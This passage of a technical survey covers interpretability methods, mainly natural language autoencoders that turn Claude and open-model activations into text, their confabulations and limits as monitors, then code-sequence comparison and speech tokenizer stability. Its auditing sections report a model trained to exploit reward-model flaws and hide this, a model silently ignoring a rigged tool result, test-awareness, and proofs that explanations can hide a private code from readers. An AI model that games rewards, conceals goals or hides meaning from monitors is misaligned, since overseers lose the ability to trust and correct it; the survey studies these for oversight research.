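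The network might still store "cats as subject" as a single unit, much as a sparse autoencoder might learn one feature for "red square". To check, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out when fitting the approximation, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the pairs were unrelated units, no method could do better than guessing how the n missing pairs were arranged, which would succeed 1/n! of the time, or one time in six for three pairs. The approximations did much better than that for nearly all networks. The exceptions were one type of small network on interleaving and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

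The structure is approximate, and it sometimes follows word order rather than grammar. In seven language models, roles based on word order fitted the vector at the full stop of a complex sentence better than roles based on syntax did. For GPT-OSS, a separately trained decoder recovered the whole sentence from 71% of the model's own vectors at a middle layer, but from 96% of the approximations of those vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that the network follows the symbolic scheme imperfectly and that the approximation removes some of the noise.

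These results imply that a network can have and use symbolic structure without any discrete tokens inside. Codes still give readers a visible list of parts without requiring them to propose fillers or roles first, whereas McCoy and colleagues had to supply both. The chosen roles can also be too rich. For example, roles that count positions from both ends can fit a network that encodes only positions from the left, so a good fit doesn't prove that the network represents both. A short program could solve each of the tasks perfectly, and it is still unknown how much of a vector for ordinary prose such filler-role pairs could account for.

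## Representations written out as ordinary text

A code's index is an arbitrary label, and training doesn't favor one numbering over another. Suppose an image model has 512 codes, and code 17 appears wherever there is grass. Someone could swap the numbers 17 and 300 in the encoder's output and make the decoder swap them back before it rebuilds the image. The reconstructed images and their scores would stay the same, but a reader who had learned that 17 means grass would now be wrong. The same holds for any other renumbering.

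English words seem to avoid this problem, because people already agree on what they mean. An English description of an activation is also a sequence of tokens from a language model's finite vocabulary, and a decoder can try to rebuild the activation from it. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published a method for doing this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained pairs of language models to describe activations from Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, and rebuild them from the descriptions. They called each pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

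### How the method works

An NLA starts from a target model, whose activations the researchers want to read. They leave this model unchanged and make two copies of it. One copy becomes the activation verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, and the other becomes the activation reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. A round trip works as follows:

1. The target model processes a text. The researchers record its activation h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and rescale it to length 1.
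2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one place in the prompt, the activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of a word's embedding. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z, which consists of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads z inside another fixed prompt. It has only the layers up to the one that produced h. A learned matrix and offset turn its activation at the last token into an estimate of h, written AR(z).
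4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

The reconstructor never receives h or the original text, so anything it recovers about a particular activation must come from the explanation. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's average squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, an FVE of 0.7 means the NLA's error is 0.15.

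The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer can't, because choosing a word blocks the gradient just as choosing a code does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. In their version for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and each receives a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖². If three explanations give errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely.

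The verbalizer and reconstructor don't train well if they both start as plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer hasn't been trained on inputs where a late-layer activation replaces a word, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages cut off at a random point and write a short summary of each, concentrating on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the passage stopped. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

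During reinforcement learning, a penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting from this style. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare the verbalizer's current word probabilities with those it had after the warm start. These safeguards matter because the reconstruction loss does not measure readability. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

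The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end chips. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for every activation.

### Evidence that the texts are informative

In its announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such explanations also inform a reader, using five evaluations in which they could tell beforehand what an activation should contain. Bazzani and Mossing describe one of these evaluations in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). It uses a list of about 30 multiple-choice questions with one option marked in each.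 The marked options are either all correct or all incorrect, and the explanation has to reveal which.

Scores improved over training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model with access to the original input would probably do well on all five tests. The results therefore show that the texts become more informative, but not that anyone needs an NLA to get this information.

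Text that looks like English could still carry a hidden code, for instance in the order of its passages or the choice between synonyms. To test for this, the researchers altered finished explanations and measured how much the FVE fell. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French caused only small losses, which didn't grow during training. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mainly on the words' ordinary meanings. The explanations also agreed well with the features that sparse autoencoders found in the same activations, though this agreement is hard to measure exactly because the explanations often contain claims too specific for a feature to support.

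Changing the activation and checking that the text changes to match provides a different kind of evidence. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this with word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They combined the activations of the first three words using the same arithmetic that works for word embeddings, then gave the result to the verbalizer, which had trained only on single activations. With NLAs for four open models, 80 to 87% of the texts named the missing fourth word, and hardly any named the subtracted word.

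The verbalizer might have produced "queen" only because the word is related to "woman". To check, Blasi Núñez and colleagues picked out the analogies in which the third word's activation alone never produced the fourth word. In these cases, the combined activation still produced the fourth word in 77 to 82% of texts. So the verbalizer does respond to what is in the vector, at least for single well-known words.

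### False details

A sentence can be false, unlike a code, which can be inconsistent but makes no claim. Many of the claims in NLA explanations are wrong. One explanation of a prompt about a rhyming couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Researchers call this invention of plausible details confabulation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe it as a significant shortcoming and ask for tests that are hard to game. Their website, Neuronpedia, lets anyone try NLAs for open models.

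Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split explanations into separate claims and check each one against the original passage. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about specific details. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were similarly related to the passage. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and give little weight to a detail that appears once.

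The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though deleting a single true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the pattern was noisy. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeats the training on three open models and finds that confabulation rises as reconstruction improves.

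A false claim can still help the reconstructor. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the passage concerns Korean history, which brings the reconstructor's estimate closer to the right activation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), Dingeto tested individual claims by reversing them and found that a reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false.

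The loss can also fail to reward a true and useful detail. *Understanding Confabulation* shows that added detail does not lower the loss if it leaves the average of the possible activations unchanged. Suppose an explanation fits four activations equally well, and they lie the same small distance north, south, east and west of a centre. The reconstructor's best guess is the centre. A further sentence that rules out east and west halves the possibilities, but the best guess is still the centre, with the same average error.

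### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem is built into the method. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs to know which activation it is. It doesn't need to know what the activation does in the model. Their example is an explanation with two parts:

- The state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately".
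- It is the model deciding to soften bad news.

The first part may be enough to locate the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. Yet the second part is what a person investigating the model most wants to know.

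They contrast this with tests that intervene on the model. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found features for Texas that seemed to lead to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the Texas features had played no part in the computation, the answer probably would not have changed in this way, so the test could have refuted the explanation. A reconstruction score does not test what an activation does in this way.

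The deletion experiment fits their argument. Deleting false claims related to the passage affected the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning rather than truth. The experiment also deleted only claims about the input text, and none about what the model was doing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to treat explanations as hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that those means are missing where people most want to use NLAs. If a model is hiding an objective, or suspects that it is being tested and doesn't mention it, there is usually no independent record to check the explanation against. Šekrst and Geld propose testing a sample of the claims about an activation's role against the model's behaviour, and reporting all such claims separately from those that only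 identify the activation. They also propose publishing the rate of false claims about the input as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

The argument about the score is convincing, but it doesn't show that the claims about an activation's role are false. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and might describe that model's states fairly well for reasons unrelated to the reward. Evidence that it does would have to come from something other than the FVE.

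### The relabelling proof

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, extends the point about renumbered codes to texts. Let σ be a relabelling that turns every possible text into another one, with no two texts turned into the same one. For example, σ might exchange the words "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. Now apply σ to everything the verbalizer (AV) writes, and have the reconstructor (AR) undo it before reading. The round trip is

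(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV,

where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. The relabelling cancels out, so the reconstructions and every score based on them stay the same. But a person who reads the new explanations in the ordinary way will think that a conversation about trademarks is about copyright. If σ scrambles all texts at random, the explanations tell this person nothing at all, and the FVE is still the same. So no FVE, not even a perfect 1, can guarantee that a reader learns anything true.

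Actual training doesn't pick a relabelling at random, because the warm start and the penalty keep the text close to ordinary English. Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and usefulness to a reader might go together in the NLAs that training produces, but they don't always. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who gave one NLA a warm start on deliberately implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

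The French translations can't rule out a relabelling of this kind either. If a verbalizer always wrote "king" when the passage mentioned a queen, and the reconstructor had learned to correct for it, "roi" would work about as well as "king", because translation preserves a sentence's meaning even when the sentence is false. The test is still good evidence against codes hidden in word order or choice of synonym.

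Denamganaï also proves a limit on what an explanation can add. Let Y be any fact that the conversation settles, such as whether the user asked about trademarks, and let T be the transcript, h the activation and Z the explanation. If I stands for the information that one thing gives about another, then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T).

The model computes the activation from the transcript, and the verbalizer writes the explanation from the activation, so neither step can add information about the conversation. Someone who can read the transcript learns nothing more about the conversation from the explanation, though the explanation is perhaps more convenient. An NLA is more useful for learning about the model's own processing, which the transcript may not reveal.

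### Telling true accounts from false ones

Denamganaï then measured what a reader can learn, using the published NLAs for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The test used one activation from near the end of each real conversation, with 96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma.

A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation's topic, its general character, and what the user and the assistant did. The model then made up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Denamganaï kept a false version only if its new words did not appear in the conversation and a judge that had read the conversation preferred the true account, regardless of which was shown first.

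Different monitors then had to pick out the true account. A monitor here is anything that ranks the candidates using some piece of evidence, such as a language model that has read the explanation. Its score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. But the rivals are all edits of one original, and a monitor can sometimes spot the original without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore ran each monitor again with evidence from a different conversation and reported the gain,

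gain = (A − F)/(1 − F),

where A is the score with the right evidence and F is the score with the wrong evidence. For a language model that read Qwen's explanations, A was 0.615 and F was 0.563, which gives a gain of 12%.

In an easier version of the task, the false candidates were true accounts of other conversations. For Qwen, nearly all the monitors that used the explanation or the activation had gains of 58 to 74%. The same monitors did much worse against the close rivals. The table gives Qwen's results, first with the true account as originally written and then with a paraphrase of it.

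| Evidence | Monitor | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Language model | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Explanation | Language model | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Explanation | The NLA's own reconstructor | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Activation | Linear probe | 17.3% | 4.9% |

For Gemma, a language model given the explanation gained 26% with the original wording and 25% with the paraphrase. The reconstructor compared its vector for each candidate with its vector for the explanation. Its gain with the paraphrase was too small to distinguish from zero, which suggests it had mostly been matching the original wording. The linear probe's gain with the paraphrase was also too small to distinguish from zero.

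Identifying an input is much easier than choosing between close accounts of it, because a rough summary is enough. The description "a legal question about a brand name" can pick out one conversation among many, but it doesn't settle whether the user asked about trademark or copyright. Anurin, whom Denamganaï also cites, found that the published NLAs largely summarise their input.

Some of the missing detail may not have been in the activation for the verbalizer to describe. A single activation from near the end of a conversation needn't contain every fact from the beginning, and the linear probe, which used the activation directly, did no better than the verbalizer. However, that probe was trained to predict an embedding of the whole transcript, and one trained for a specific question might have recovered more. The near-perfect result for the transcript is also partly due to how the test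 was constructed, because a judge with the transcript had already removed the rivals it found convincing.

A private language between verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't explain the low gains. Gemma's reconstructor had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, but it separated true from false accounts about as well from Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor do seem to share some conventions that other reconstructors don't pick up. With the original wording, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more from Gemma's explanations than Qwen's reconstructor did.

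Other ways of turning an activation into text did no better. The language-model monitor gained at most 7% from the logit lens and 19% from an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. Denamganaï gave the Oracle only a general request to describe the text.

### A fact about the model's processing

A second experiment concerned whether a hint caused the model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Some prompts included a hint, for instance that a Stanford professor had indicated a certain option. If a model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, the hint had caused its answer. As a control, Denamganaï placed the same hint on the option that the model chose without it. The transcripts look alike in both cases, and only the run without the hint distinguishes them.

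Here the activation contained the information, since a linear probe trained on labelled examples could separate the two cases. On MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, the probe scored 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its subject and that an answer was due. Monitors that used the explanations gained no more than 8%.

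This is stronger evidence against the explanations than the first experiment, because the probe shows that the missing fact was available. But it covers only one kind of fact at one token position, the position where the probe worked best on Qwen. An explanation of another token might have mentioned the hint. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on this question, while the verbalizer had to select a few things to describe about the activation without being given the question.

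### Checks from outside the method

The best reply to these objections is that some claims about a model's processing have turned out to be right. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

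In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had relied on an answer it had already worked out. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also showed that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result. Šekrst and Geld say reconstruction can't support this kind of claim about what a state does, but here an independent method supported it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could also change some of a model's outputs by editing an explanation and steering the model with the edited version. But these are selected cases, so they don't show how often an explanation turns out to be wrong.

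An auditing game tested whether an NLA helps uncover a model's hidden motive. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to discover the motive without access to the training data. According to Anthropic, it succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. The rate is low, but the improvement can be measured without relying on the FVE. The verbalizer was itself a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on its own knowledge of the flaws as well as on the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what the activation contained.

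Evidence about whether models suspect that they are being tested is harder to interpret. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in the explanations for 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and for less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but they argue that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to these changes in the same way, so the experiments don't establish that the model believes it is in a test.

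### Training for more than reconstruction

In work from November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs are useful for auditing and tried to improve them. Using an NLA on the open model Qwen3-8B, they chose three facts about a text that the model might use to predict words but can't easily report: a blogger's age group, the period in which an author wrote, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen for each fact using 32 wordings, and gave it either the text or NLA explanations of several activations from the text. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the explanations than from the text.

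This is consistent with the limit that Denamganaï proved. The explanations can't contain more information about the text than the text itself, but they can make a fact easier to use. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate with the text alone than Qwen was with the explanations.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations reveal that a misleading hint had caused an error. Scores rose at first but stopped improving after about 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Unlike a person who takes the text at face value, the judge first read 48 other explanations with the correct labels, so it could learn which phrases tended to accompany a hint's influence even if no explanation mentioned the hint.

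More training sometimes made the explanations less useful. Scores for identifying historical period and for naming a method the model might have used to solve a maths problem rose during the first 100 rounds and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help the reconstructor more.

A verbalizer could earn much of its reward by repeating the input, which a person could read directly. When the verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, the longest run of words it copied from the input averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64.

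Their main changes were to feed activations from 28 layers and a learned summary of earlier positions into the verbalizer, and to reward accuracy directly. For the last 50 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the text and with several continuations by the target model, then scored the explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9. This score accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. The share of accurate claims about the text rose substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the explanations became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

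Rewarding accuracy from the beginning taught the verbalizer to be vague. For example, one passage announced an event at which students of Korean would receive awards. The standard NLA wrongly placed the event at two other universities, while the version rewarded for accuracy from the beginning called it an "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Shorter accuracy training mostly avoided this vagueness.

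The accuracy reward covers only claims the judge can check against the text or its continuations. Claims about the model's inner state don't affect this reward, so the training doesn't directly make them more reliable.

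## Comparing two representations by their codes

People can compare two English descriptions by reading them. Two sequences of learned codes are harder to read, but a computer can still check whether they are identical, which codes they share and where they differ. Dense vectors have no symbols to match, so researchers usually measure how close they are.

### Matching, counting and aligning

Suppose a network turns one recording into the codes 1 2 3 4 and another into 2 3 4 1. An exact match requires the same codes in the same order, so these two don't match. Counting shared codes ignores the order. The usual score for this overlap is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct codes found in both sequences divided by the number found in either. Here it is 4/4 = 1, the highest possible.

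The edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, is 2, because deleting the 1 at the beginning and inserting a 1 at the end is enough. A computer finds this number by filling in a table, where D(i, j) is the distance between the first i codes of one sequence and the first j codes of the other:

D(i, j) = min{D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c}.

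The cost c is 0 if code i of the first sequence is the same as code j of the second, and 1 otherwise. The normalised distance, which divides by the length of the longer sequence, is 2/4 = 0.5. The steps that led to the minimum also give an alignment:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Second recording | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The alignment shows that both recordings contain the run 2 3 4, which comes one place earlier in the second.

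The most common way to compare dense vectors is cosine similarity, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If each recording has a single vector, a cosine of 0.8 doesn't show which parts of the recordings are alike. The product u·v is a sum with one term per coordinate, but people can rarely interpret a single coordinate, so explaining the similarity score requires something like sparse features.

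This makes codes look better than they are, because the alignment depends only on having a sequence, which dense vectors can also form. Many networks produce a dense vector for each moment of a recording, and dynamic time warping, an old method from speech recognition, aligns two series of vectors in much the same way. Codes add exact matching, which needs no threshold but is informative only if the code is consistent.

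### Close vectors with different codes

In the four-code example from earlier, codes 1 to 4 have the vectors (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The vector (0.49, 0.1) is nearest to code 1, while (0.51, 0.1) and (1.4, 0.4) are both nearest to code 2. The first two vectors are 0.02 apart and get different codes. The last two are about 0.94 apart, 47 times as far, and share a code. Checking whether the codes are equal gives a misleading answer for both pairs. (Cosine similarity misses the difference too. It is above 0.99 for both pairs, because it ignores length.)

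Residual codes can make the mismatch look worse. With the second codebook from the earlier example, (0.49, 0.1) becomes "1, 1" and (0.51, 0.1) becomes "2, 2". The sequences now differ in both positions, even though the decoded vectors, (0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0), are closer together than the vectors for codes 1 and 2 in the first codebook.

A substitution matrix reduces the problem by giving each pair of codes its own score, so that exchanging similar codes costs less than exchanging dissimilar ones. The score takes the place of c in the formula above. Biologists have long compared proteins this way, and a learned alphabet for protein shapes comes with its own matrix. The simplest choice for a codebook is the distance between the code vectors:

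| Code | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Replacing a code with a neighbouring one now adds less to the distance than replacing it with the one at the opposite corner. The researcher also has to choose a weight for insertions and deletions. If each adds 0.5, deleting one code and inserting another adds 1, so the 1.41 in the matrix never has any effect.

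The matrix of distances between codes only partly fixes the problem. It puts (0.49, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.1) at a distance of 1, although they are 0.02 apart, and it still puts the two vectors that share code 2 at a distance of 0. By the triangle inequality, the error is at most the sum of the distances from the two vectors to their codes. For the first pair, those distances are about 0.5 each, so the upper bound on the error is about 1.

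A finer codebook makes the matrix more accurate. For example, 121 codes spaced 0.1 apart would cover the same square, and every vector in the square would be within 0.071 of its code. The matrix could then be wrong by at most about 0.14. But this codebook has many more boundaries, so a small change in a vector is more likely to change its code.

Comparing codes with such a matrix amounts to comparing rounded dense vectors, so the remaining difference from embeddings is mostly convenience. A codebook of 512 codes has 130,816 pairs, so a computer can calculate every distance once and store it, and a person can look up how similar any two codes are. Identical codes are also still easy to spot in an alignment. However, the matrix makes similarity a matter of degree again, which codes were supposed to avoid.

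The scores can also come from data instead of from the code vectors. One common form is

s(a, b) = log₂(p_ab / (p_a p_b)),

where p_ab is how often codes a and b line up in pairs of sequences known to match, and p_a and p_b are how often each code occurs. Higher scores now mean greater similarity, so the best alignment has the highest total.

In the imaginary codebook described earlier, each of 25 speakers has a separate code for each of 40 phonemes. Two speakers who say the same word share no codes, so their edit distance is at its maximum. But in matching recordings by randomly chosen speakers, two codes for the same phoneme would line up 40 times as often as they would by chance. They would score log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 however far apart their vectors were. A matrix of these scores can therefore include similarities that the distances between vectors don't reflect, though someone has to supply the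 matching pairs. Researchers can train dense embeddings on matching pairs too, so this isn't an advantage of codes.

### How stable speech units are

Speech is a good test of how much boundaries matter in practice, because researchers can alter a recording without changing its words. In *Augmentation Invariant Discrete Representation for Generative Spoken Language Modeling*, Gat, Kreuk and colleagues (2022) changed the speed of recordings by up to 20%, shifted the pitch by up to four semitones, added simulated room echo, or mixed in background noise. They turned each version into codes by running k-means on vectors from the speech model HuBERT.

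Slowing speech down mostly repeats codes, so they first collapsed each run of identical codes into one. They then computed what they call unit edit distance, which is the edit distance between the original and altered sequences divided by the original's length. The table gives it as a percentage, before and after the training described below.

| Change to the recording | 50 codes, before | 50 codes, after | 500 codes, before | 500 codes, after |
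|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 39.6 | 26.9 | 50.6 | 36.5 |
| Pitch | 44.3 | 30.2 | 58.9 | 40.8 |
| Echo | 28.3 | 19.9 | 39.7 | 25.8 |
| Noise | 29.7 | 24.7 | 36.5 | 27.5 |

These are large changes for recordings of the same words. The larger codebook was less stable in every case, perhaps because it has more boundaries between codes.

To make the codes more stable, Gat and colleagues kept HuBERT frozen and trained a small network to replace k-means. The network received the vectors of an altered recording and learned to output the codes that k-means had assigned to the original. Their loss adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up the two sequences, so the altered recording could be longer or shorter than the original. They then repeated the training, using each trained network to supply the target codes for the next. This reduced the unit edit distance by 17% to 35% across all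 the codebook sizes and alterations they tested.

A low distance alone doesn't show that the codes are good because, as Gat and colleagues point out, giving every sound the same code would produce a perfect score. So they also ran the ABX test, which measures how well codes distinguish phonemes. With 500 codes and different speakers, the error rate on clean recordings fell from 7.0% to 5.7%, so the new codes hadn't become stable by ignoring differences between phonemes. Training HuBERT as well made the codes even more stable but worsened the ABX results.

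A change of code is sometimes correct. For example, codes meant to capture intonation should change when the speaker's pitch does, although codes meant to capture only the words should not. Adding mild background noise is a clearer test because hardly anyone wants the codes to represent it.

In *StableToken*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested speech tokenizers with noise that left the speech perfectly intelligible. The most stable tokenizer trained on speech recognition still had an average unit edit distance of 26.2%. For SpeechTokenizer, which uses residual codes, the distance was 26.7% with only the first codebook, 45.4% with three and 62.1% with all eight. Later codes describe small remainders, which noise can easily alter, and a change in the first code alters every remainder after it.

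The paper's own tokenizer reached 10.2% with a codebook of 8,192 codes. Five branches each convert a vector into 13 binary digits, and a majority vote on each digit produces the code. The vote can recover the right code even when every branch is wrong. For example, if the right code is 101 and three branches produce 001, 111 and 100, the majority for each digit is still 101. During training, a random minority of the branches receive a noisy version of the recording, and a loss pulls all the branches' outputs towards their average.

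In November 2026, Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues, in *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*, repeated the comparison on other recordings. These are the average distances for tokenizers that produce 25 codes per second:

| Tokenizer | Unit edit distance (%) |
|---|---|
| Kanade | 61.5 |
| FocalCodec | 58.9 |
| CosyVoice2 | 35.4 |
| Facto (their own) | 27.3 |
| StableToken | 8.5 |

Kanade and FocalCodec both start from dense vectors from WavLM, a speech model trained partly to cope with noise. Yet when Van Niekerk and colleagues simply applied k-means to WavLM's vectors, the distance was only about 25%. The k-means version produced 50 codes per second, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that stable dense vectors don't guarantee stable codes. Much depends on the quantizer and how it was trained.

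Facto removes information about the speaker before clustering. It decomposes the vectors of many speakers into a part they share and a transformation for each speaker, then clusters only the shared part. On its own, this step lowered the distance only a little, from 31.1% to 30.0% with vectors reduced to 12 numbers, as in Facto, and from 25.3% to 22.5% with 256 numbers.

Unit edit distance ignores how similar two codes are, so some of the changes in these tests may have hardly affected the decoded sound. A distance with a substitution matrix could separate those changes from the serious ones.

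### Choosing a measure and a baseline

Different measures can rank the same tokenizers differently. In *PairAlign*, Banerjee and Arora (2026) trained a decoder to produce the same short code sequence for a recording and an altered copy of it. They compared it with two versions of an ordinary nearest-code tokenizer on 4,620 three-second recordings, each with and without added noise. Edit similarity rises as normalised edit distance falls.

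| Tokenizer | Codes per recording | Exact matches | Jaccard similarity | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest code | 87.3 | 0% | 0.616 | 0.459 |
| Nearest code, also trained to match pairs | 69.8 | 0% | 0.687 | 0.530 |
| PairAlign | 34.6 | 1.7% | 0.651 | 0.554 |

The second tokenizer performs best on shared codes, and PairAlign performs best on edit similarity. Exact matching is almost useless here because nearly every pair of sequences differs somewhere.

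In a separate test with milder alterations, Banerjee and Arora found that an average pair of nearest-code sequences differed by 18.4 substitutions, 8.6 insertions and 6.8 deletions. Comparing the codes position by position would have misaligned the sequences after the first unmatched insertion or deletion. PairAlign's sequences needed 9.5 edits in total instead of 33.7, partly because they were only a third as long.

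Shorter sequences are also faster to compare. The edit-distance table has one cell for each pair of positions, so comparing sequences a third as long takes about a ninth of the computation.

A distance is also hard to interpret without knowing how far apart unrelated items are. Banerjee and Arora cut each recording into 12 pieces, shuffled them, and encoded the result. With PairAlign, the shuffled version was 2.57 times as far from the original as the altered copy was, compared with 1.89 times for the nearest-code tokenizer. PairAlign's codes therefore depend on the order of the sounds as well as which sounds occur. A test like this also detects a tokenizer that produces the same sequence for every input. PairAlign could reach apparently perfect agreement in this way when Banerjee and Arora removed some of the training terms that prevent it.

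Sarkar and Magimai-Doss's study of animal calls shows why the baseline matters. In one collection, the codes from their Gumbel-softmax quantizer were about 0.75 apart on average, whether the calls were of the same type and from the same animal or differed in both. Someone who saw only the distance for different calls might have concluded that the codes separated calls well by type and animal.

### Edit distance between tokenizations of the same text

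A model may treat two sequences differently even when the edit distance between them is small. The clearest evidence comes from ordinary text tokens, and it applies to learned codes only by analogy, because text tokens come from a fixed table and the model usually learns from just one way of splitting each text. The same letters can be split in many other ways. "Hotwire", for example, might become "Hot" and "wire", or "H", "ot" and "wire".

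Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, gave five language models prompts that they could complete with a correct fact. They then split each prompt in 30 other ways and checked whether the answer still contained that fact. They tried to predict this from two measures:

- The normalised edit distance between the usual token sequence and the alternative one.
- The cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for the two versions, taken about a third of the way through the model at the last token of the fact's subject.

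Each measure's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random version that kept the answer as closer to the original than a random version that lost it. Guessing gives 0.5. Cosine similarity was the better predictor in all 30 combinations of the five models and six data sets, scoring between 0.684 and 0.850, while edit distance scored between 0.526 and 0.674.

This comparison unfairly favors dense representations, because the internal vectors already reflect some of the model's processing of the tokens. An edit distance between learned codes from the same layer might have done better. Still, the result shows that counting differences between input tokens is a poor substitute for examining how the model represents them.

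Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, suggest a reason. They took 20 sentences and split one token at a time into two, at each of 526 possible places. Each split has an edit distance of exactly 2 (one substitution and one insertion). They measured how much each split changed −log p, where p is the probability that the model OLMo-2 gave to a particular continuation.

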